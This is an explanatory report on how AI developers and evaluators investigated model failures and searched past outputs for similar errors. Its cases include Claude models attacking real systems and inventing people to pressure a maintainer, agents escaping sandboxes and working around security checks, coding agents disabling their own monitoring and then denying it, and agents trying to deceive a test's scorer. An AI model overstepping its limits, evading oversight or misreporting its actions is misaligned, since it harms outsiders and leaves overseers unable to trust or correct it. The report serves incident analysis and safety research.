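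These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. They are also hard to interpret, because whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had described the situation as fake in some way, this time correctly. The newer models came to that conclusion less often and were less likely to act harmfully when they did.

The problem also appeared outside hacking exercises. In simulated software and data tasks that the models could not complete within their assigned limits, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70 per cent.

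A simpler test sampled the newer models' next turn from an old transcript. Opus 5 declined every time to proceed from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package, but it almost always went ahead from the point where the research model had begun to attack its target's neighbours. An organisation that replayed only the first case after an upgrade would have wrongly concluded that the new model had solved the problem.

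### The search for a cause in training

To investigate where the biased reasoning came from, Anthropic designed 12 scenarios that tended to bring it out, ran each one five times per model, and had a model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, which was better than several older models, which averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. Yet Mythos 5 behaved far worse than any of those older models in the rebuilt hacking exercises, so biased reasoning, at least as this test measures it, probably doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did.

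Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, was an obvious possible cause. If it had rewarded biased reasoning, the behaviour should have become more common as training went on, but it became less common. A classifier found mild forms in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in this stage and 2.0 per cent late in it. Most often the model had broken an instruction on the grounds that the tests would not check. Reckless or dishonest acts excused as taking place in a simulation were much rarer, at about 0.025 per cent of episodes, and also became less frequent. They were concentrated in computer tasks with flaws that sometimes made the intended solution unavailable.

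This is evidence that training did not directly reward the behaviour, but it does not rule out training as a cause. In those tasks the model was correct that the websites were fake. Anthropic suggests that because so much training takes place in simulations, models may assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. That assumption would do little damage in training, and counting bad episodes there would not show how the model would behave on the real internet.

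Reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, could also have contributed. Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to reward hack for another study. In a simplified simulation of the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, this version carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs. None of the eight production models tested did so.

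Anthropic found no definitive root cause, but it now considers leaving certain exercises out of Mythos 5's training a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour. The exercises were meant to teach the model appropriate limits. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these exercises and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because staff found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. It no longer thinks the exercises were a major cause of laziness.

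The second version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so a later experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning, with an average bias score of about 5.2, and continued training it with a larger and more varied set of these exercises. The resulting model scored about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. More training of this kind evidently reduces biased reasoning in simulations. It is unknown how much the smaller, earlier set would have helped, or whether any of this training would have prevented the attack.

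### How Anthropic ranks its methods

| Method | What it contributed | Limits that Anthropic acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | The first explanation, and later the passages that dismissed signs of reality | Models do not write down everything that influences them |
| Asking follow-up questions | Fewer admissions of possible harm as the run went on, and contradictory answers | The wording of a question changes the answer |
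| Resampling edited transcripts | Which changes stopped the models and which did not | Simulated tool results are imperfect, and earlier misbehaviour remains in the transcript |
| Reading activations | Hints of doubts that the model did not express | The tools can invent things, or produce only single words |

Anthropic trusts the reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and activations, whose results depend on details of the set-up. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the history of the inquiry, because reading the reasoning produced the explanation that Anthropic had to withdraw, and the edited reruns gave some of the clearest grounds for withdrawing it. In defence of the ranking, Anthropic read the reasoning much more thoroughly the second time, and the follow-up questions showed how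 the model's answers changed during the run.

Model graders classified most of the outputs, and Anthropic could not check all their decisions by hand. Given this, the fall from 69 to 23 per cent for Opus 4.7 is firmer evidence than the rate of 82 per cent for Mythos 5 in the rebuilt exercises, because the fall is a comparison between conditions.

Its researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The reruns partly avoid this question because they measure what changes a model's actions, which is usually more useful to know when choosing a corrective action.

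### The UK AISI incident

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in a test that Anthropic did not run. On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers from one of its hacking evaluations. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

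UK AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured connection could not explain what happened. Its first account of the causes included the agent's persistence, the difficulty of the task, the open connection and the lack of any instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The prompt could not explain every case, because agents had also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. UK AISI wrote that it could not yet be certain what the agent had believed, which was more cautious than Anthropic had been five days earlier.

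On 23 October the two organisations published separate analyses of the Mythos 5 transcripts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes UK AISI's experiments. The researchers took a compaction summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

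After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but with all 16 additions it still continued the attack in every sample. Even when the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

Anthropic had stopped the PyPI attack with a single plain line. The position of the text may explain the difference. Anthropic's line was in the latest tool result, while UK AISI's additions were in a summary that moved further back in the context with every turn, as had the less effective scope reminders. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that operators would normally put such limits in the system prompt or a user's message, where a model might follow them more reliably.

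Järviniemi and colleagues then examined how the model justified its claim that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 had found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, and often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI. But a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and counted them in the models' answers. Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. These justifications all favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary mistakes should sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that the motive was to complete the task.

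Other models had some of the same faults. In the edited-summary experiment, six of the seven models, all but Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and each of the other six models in 8 per cent or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

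Järviniemi and colleagues consider their findings consistent with Anthropic's September assessment. In both incidents, Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating real targets as simulated, and it kept attacking in situations where it would acknowledge possible harm if asked. Both investigations also found milder versions of these problems in other models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's treatment of the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty".

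The two groups' agreement is useful but not fully independent, because they shared findings as they worked and relied on transcripts of the same model and on similar software for simulating scenarios. UK AISI also had little information about how Anthropic trained its models, so it had only indirect evidence for its suggestion that training had favoured finishing tasks over respecting limits.

Sources appear to disagree about why newer Claude models do better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the explanation as either improved training or greater awareness of being tested. In September Anthropic had credited changes in training, citing its experiment with extra exercises. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of the simulated scenarios, while newer Claude models did so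 much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or had just recognised the test. Both could be true, since Anthropic's experiment shows that training can reduce biased reasoning, but not that it accounts for the whole improvement.

Anthropic and UK AISI have each arranged to share material with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it, for an initial eight weeks. That access could help METR investigate how training contributed to the incidents, which was the question UK AISI was least able to investigate.

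## What other published investigations found

Most published accounts of AI errors are shorter than those of the Claude cybersecurity incidents, and most concern failures that users or other outsiders had already noticed. But they cover a wider range of causes, and in several the developer again had to replace or extend its first explanation.

### Instructions: Grok's replies in 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. The next day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. In its statement, quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said only that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White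 Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that someone had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI reversed the change and promised further checks. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) points out. The nuclear inspectors' list of common mistakes includes treating the breach of a rule as the cause, and this looks like an example. A fuller investigation would have explained why an unreviewed change could reach the public twice. xAI has since published Grok's prompts, which gives outsiders some chance of spotting such a change.

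In July Grok posted hate speech and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk first said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI later found that an update to other code had restored a set of old instructions, which remained live for 16 hours. It identified the harmful lines by ablation, removing parts of a system to see what changes. In the statement reproduced by Willison (2025), one line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and keep the conversation engaging. As a result, Grok tended to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hateful ones.

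The ablations helped explain the symptom Musk had described. But xAI published no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much each line contributed or whether the lines were harmful only in combination. The company deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Its promise in May had covered employees' changes to the prompt, but the July instructions came in through an update elsewhere, so checks limited to prompt changes might have missed them.

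### Serving software and the harness: Claude's worse answers

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 9 September it reported in its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found and resolved "two separate issues" (reproduced in IsDown, 2025). Three days later it updated the log to add another model to those affected. Anthropic published its full account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, on 17 September.

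| Fault | Effect | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error, from 5 August | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
| Server misconfiguration, from 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious errors | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (no share published) |
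| Compiler bug, exposed in late August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable token | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5 and suspected for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 (no share published) |

A fault that affects few requests can still affect many people. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If 1 per cent of requests were misrouted at random, a user who sent 36 would have about a 30 per cent chance of being affected. The actual errors were clustered, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore got several poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

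An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler bug. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added the workaround. In August 2025 its engineers traced the dropped tokens to a mismatch in numerical precision, corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround. The mismatch was a real cause, but correcting it was not enough because the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens.

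The evidence for this diagnosis is unusually good because the engineers produced a short piece of code that gave wrong results on the specialised chips and correct ones on ordinary processors. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, which was a sensible precaution because it was easy.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed these problems because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault could annoy users without much affecting test scores, which were also noisy. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about. Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, added a test for unexpected characters, and developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software. It also committed to running quality checks continuously on the systems that serve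 customers.

Seven months later there was a similar episode with different causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced a month of complaints to three changes in the harness:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It reversed this decision on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. The software was meant to do this once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but it did so on every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
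- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. In combination with other prompt changes, it made Claude's coding worse.

The changes looked like one vague decline because they affected different users at different times. Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the memory bug at first, partly because an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed it in most of their sessions. The length limit had passed several weeks of tests. One evaluation showed a drop of 3 per cent only when the investigators removed instructions line by line and used a broader set of evaluations.

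Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the same version as customers and to test every prompt change on each model. It also checked whether a better review could have caught the memory bug. When given all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Trying a proposed check on the original error is an easy test that appears in few of the other case reports, though it cannot show how often the check would raise false alarms.

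### Training rewards: flattery and goblins

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions within days and then withdrew the update. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

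OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a more complicated explanation. The model update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the model's memory of earlier chats made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

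OpenAI could have retrained the model without the thumbs-up reward to find out which part of the update was responsible, but it reported no such experiment and called its conclusions an "early assessment".

OpenAI's review before release missed the problem because it had no specific test for sycophancy and relied partly on a trial in which users seemed to like the new model. People may well like being flattered, so the trial shared a weakness with the reward. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company has since added sycophancy tests and committed to letting behaviour problems block a release, even when the measurable results look good.

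OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more thorough investigation of a more harmless habit. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. When mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, the company looked at which users were seeing them.

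Many users had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response, on average, as the rest. If the models had just picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. This explained why the model mentioned creatures under the Nerdy instructions, but not why it also did so without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The investigators concluded that the habit had spread from outputs produced under the Nerdy instructions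 to those produced without them, probably helped by a feedback loop in which OpenAI reused the model's own outputs as training examples.

The investigators also reviewed GPT-5.5's training examples to see how far the problem extended. They found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become similar habits, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

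OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool for GPT-5.5, which suppresses the habit without removing the cause. The explanation fits several independent observations and is better supported than the one for sycophancy. However, OpenAI did not report training a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared.

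### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures by an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but too late to contain the error, since six later record-setting entries cited it.

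In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and worked around a security check that blocked it. OpenAI again begins its explanation with the model's persistence. A model that keeps trying has more chances to find a weakness, and a safeguard that approves actions one at a time may miss what a series of them will lead to. The company also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions over long runs.

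OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions, gave users a better view of long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it. It then recreated some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI published no counts and acknowledged that the model would not necessarily repeat an action when a case was replayed. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

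### The dispute over patching

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing access and for its candour, but thought it had left the central problem in place. He thinks the model puts finishing its task above following its instructions and its user's evident wishes. He finds it plausible that better memory helped somewhat, but doesn't believe the model tried to escape because it forgot it shouldn't. He argues that the new safeguards mostly catch attempts without changing the priorities that lead to them, and that a more capable model may behave in ways nobody has thought to monitor. He writes that patching each failure while this remains true means "sitting on a time bomb". He suggests that the right response might even be to restart training, because otherwise the model might learn to hide its misbehaviour, though he concedes that this standard currently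 looks unreasonable.

OpenAI argues for learning from deployment because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. It says limited, monitored use exposes failures while the company can still contain them, and each failure can then become a test for the next version. OpenAI also reports that models that improved on tests based on real incidents behaved more safely in use. That would answer much of the objection, but the company gives no figures.

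Mowshowitz accepts that gradual deployment provides early warnings, so the disagreement is mainly about how to respond to them. Anthropic's experience gives each side some support. Claude Sonnet 4.5's good results on the blackmail test did not carry over to unfamiliar situations. But more varied exercises reduced Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so training in response to an incident can do more than fix that one case.

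OpenAI reported what its safeguards caught, but not whether its model tried to get around its limits less often. A monitor that catches every attempt would make the system safer without changing how often the model tries. The most relevant evidence would be how often the model still tries in situations unlike the known failures.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. The initial explanation, repeated in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, was that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. In August, two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a different explanation. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk,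 Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

Many of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible. They were often right, since the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires. Within hours the agents had found another way to produce the expected answers. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers not obtained in the approved way, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the main motive for the attack was based partly on a mistake about the scoring.

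The two explanations suggest different fixes. Protecting the solutions better would address theft, but it would do little about agents that have impossible tasks and a strong drive to pass. Removing those tasks might help more. So might letting agents report that a task is impossible, which worked in Anthropic's reruns.

The evidence on motive comes mostly from the agents' own reasoning. According to Greenblatt's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents most often said they joined to learn about the scorer. Others wanted credentials or shared infrastructure, and some wanted solutions to particular tasks, so the original explanation was partly right. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran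 on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and Wijk and colleagues warn that its summaries may be too charitable.

Reruns could have tested the stated motives, for example by telling agents truthfully how the scoring worked. But the investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. These measures contained a dangerous model but also prevented the most informative experiment. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either.

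The inquiry also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined in, but the investigators had no mandate to pursue this. Their findings help explain what the agents were trying to achieve much more than why the models were willing to attack a real company to achieve it.

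### An error without a satisfying explanation

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work. One had been told not to send messages while it searched Slack, and took this as a reason to stop automatic alerts to the security team, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The other removed a monitor so that a program would match a reference version, then told the user that it had not.

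The agents were aware of the monitoring. In *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, Zorz (2026) reports that the first agent initially decided that its instruction did not apply to safety alerts, then changed its mind. Another agent had clearly told the second never to disable the monitor. When the second agent delegated the work, it weakened this to an instruction to monitor "as appropriate", which both it and its subagent then took as permission to remove the monitor.

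OpenAI is considering two explanations. The models may not understand why monitoring matters and may treat it like any other obstacle to finishing a task, or they may have a specific tendency to evade it. The company plans to compare pairs of tests, rerun the agents from the same points and examine their internal activity. A useful pair might differ only in whether a safety monitor or an ordinary component blocks the agent. If agents removed both equally often, a specific tendency to evade monitoring would be less likely. That result would not explain the false denial, although agents often misreport their actions for other reasons.

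OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet, but it has instructed its automated reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to shut down any type of work that lacks an adequate case for its safety. Blocking the behaviour doesn't require knowing its cause, and waiting for certainty would be reckless. If OpenAI also records the blocked attempts, it can check whether later changes to the models make them less frequent.

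### What case reports leave out

Most of these failures would probably have become public anyway. Grok's replies were visible to anyone on X, and users complained about Claude and ChatGPT. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. After Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used wiki sites as message boards, the company acknowledged it, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*. OpenAI said the industry lacked clear standards for disclosing such behaviour.

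Published cases are therefore a poor guide to how common each cause is. A faulty instruction that makes a public chatbot abusive attracts attention within hours, but one that makes a legal assistant slightly more likely to misstate the law may never be investigated. Companies also have more reason to publish when they have found and fixed the cause, which makes the October disclosure unusual. All of these reports concern developers' own systems, so they offer little direct evidence about how a law firm or hospital would investigate with only a customer's access.

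Outsiders can rarely check the explanations. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. METR's investigators at OpenAI could interview staff and read transcripts, but they had only part of the access METR considers necessary. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging future cooperation, though they stand by their findings. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, and that the outside investigators had not seen it beforehand.

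Few of these reports include the experiment that would best distinguish the preferred cause from other possible causes, so even an honest and detailed report may describe only the first explanation that fit the evidence.

| Case | Published evidence for the cause | A stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | xAI's statement | Ask the same questions with and without the added text |
| Grok, July 2025 | Ablations, without figures | Report the error rate with and without each line |
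| Sycophantic GPT-4o | The timing of the update and an assessment of its parts | Train again without the thumbs-up reward |
| Goblins | Reward scores, and mentions during training | Train again without the Nerdy reward |
| Hugging Face | The agents' stated reasons | Rerun the agents with solvable tasks or accurate information about scoring |

Some of these tests are expensive, and a company may reasonably decide that a habit of mentioning goblins does not justify another training run. Testing Grok's instructions would cost very little. A reader without access to the system can at least look for an alternative cause that the investigators considered and the observation that ruled it out. Both are in the goblin report and missing from xAI's May explanation.

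## Searching past outputs for the same error

Once someone has caught an error, an organisation can search its stored outputs for similar errors. This look-back search is the practical part of an extent review. Its results depend on which errors the organisation counts as similar, which records it examines and how closely it reads them.

### Three meanings of "similar"

After the false citation in the rent memo, the law firm could search for the same symptom, the same cause or the same conditions.

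| "Similar" means | What the firm examines | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same symptom: a cited decision does not exist | Every citation in the 400 memos | Real decisions cited for things the courts never held |
| Same cause: a failed database search | Every task since the login expired on 3 May | The March advice |
| Same conditions: the same assistant and template | The full text of the 400 memos | Errors in letters and contract reviews drafted from other templates |

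Searching by symptom usually takes the least effort. Searching by cause fails if the firm has misidentified the cause. Searching by conditions depends least on a theory of what went wrong, but it requires the most reading.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own hacking exercises for any sign that Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, whether or not the model had broken out. It found three incidents, all involving a connection that someone had left open by mistake. Anthropic would have missed them if it had defined the error as an escape like OpenAI's.

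Anthropic later used automated monitors to search transcripts of recent internal evaluations, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the evaluations that used the company's own isolation software, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside systems. They did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

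Anthropic's first explanation was that the models took real systems for a simulation. A search based on that explanation, for reasoning that called the internet fake, would also have missed the fourth incident, which Anthropic had not yet found. The model in that incident never described its surroundings as simulated, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. In 87 per cent of its reasoning, it treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise.

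### Which records to search

The search should go back to the earliest date the cause could have produced errors, which may be long before anyone noticed one. The law firm has used its assistant since January, so it should search from January, even if it suspects the cause was the login that expired in May. The first three Claude incidents dated from April 2026 or later, but the fourth was from January.

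Even with the right dates, the list of records may be incomplete. Anthropic's first scan covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for the relevant material. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, including the January incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling files for METR, the outside evaluator.

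Reading the 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed that incident. Anthropic discovered the gap only because it had to compile the records again for another purpose. An organisation can look for such gaps by comparing its list of outputs with one from an independent source. If the law firm's document system holds 400 memos but the developer's invoices show 430 drafting requests, the firm should find out what happened to the other 30 drafts. Some may have gone to clients as emails and never been filed.

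### A cheap filter and a closer reading

Few organisations can read every past output closely, so most searches start with a quick filter that flags anything suspicious, followed by a closer review of what it flagged.

Suppose the firm's 400 memos contain 2,800 citations. A short program looks each one up in a case database and flags 60 that it cannot find. A lawyer checks those by hand over a day or two and finds that 56 are real decisions that were misspelt or aren't covered by the database, and four are invented. One of the four is the citation from the rent memo, which the firm already knew about, so finding it again is some evidence that the search works.

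The filter should miss few errors, even if it raises many false alarms, because the lawyer never sees the outputs it doesn't flag. Its sensitivity (the share of real errors it flags) therefore matters more than its specificity (the share of sound outputs it leaves alone). The lawyer can also miss errors that the filter has flagged. If the filter flags 95 per cent of invented decisions and the lawyer recognises 90 per cent of those, the search finds about 86 per cent of them.

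After the fourth incident, Anthropic repeated its search on a far larger scale, covering about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training tasks, and the logs of subordinate agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9 per cent, that this stage flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

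Nobody could have read 9.2 million transcripts by hand. Even if Claude had wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in a thousand, people would have had about 9,200 to check, so an automated second stage was unavoidable. But model graders make mistakes, and UK AISI's *Transect* (2026), which introduces a tool for reading long transcripts, advises reviewers to check both the passages behind a grader's judgement and how the grader reached it. Reviewers can do this for flagged transcripts. To find out what the grader wrongly cleared, they also have to read a sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

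Human reviewers can also dismiss real errors that a filter has found. In a separate check of training tasks, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some faulty tasks, but reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### What "similar or worse severity" leaves out

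The result of the larger scan, published on 9 September, was limited to cases about as serious as four break-ins. It did not rule out milder unauthorised actions. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
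- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than the break-ins.

One of the errors was a false tip to the police. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had been assigned to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The message included "I may have information regarding this case" and mentioned someone who matched "the description in the area", as quoted in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government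 websites* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields empty. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

The tip was seven weeks old when Anthropic published its September result. The published sentence would have been true whether or not the run was among the 481 million transcripts, because a false tip that nobody read is less severe than breaking into a company's database. But a reader could easily have taken the sentence to mean there was nothing else to find.

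A severity threshold is reasonable for deciding whom to warn first, but not for deciding which errors are similar, because the same model behavior can cause different amounts of harm. If the site had not marked the tip as spam, a detective might have spent days on it. Mild cases can also share a cause with serious ones. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. This resembles the recklessness Anthropic had described in the break-ins.

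The assignment may also have been a cause of the error in the Philadelphia case. A model that has to invent and perform tasks on real web pages will eventually reach a page where performing the task does harm. An extent review based on that cause would check every form submitted during the same exercise, including those on sites unrelated to government. These forms would be easy to find because submitting one leaves a distinctive trace in the transcript.

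A search report is more informative if it gives the number of confirmed cases at each level of severity, including the trivial ones. The law firm, for example, would record wrong page numbers and misspelt names as well as invented decisions, even if it warned clients only about the invented decisions.

### When the conditions are everywhere

Anthropic's filter, which looked for signs of internet access, would not have helped UK AISI much. UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access in the hacking test that went wrong, so the filter would have flagged sound and faulty runs alike. The institute had to search instead for actions on the live internet outside the scope of the test.

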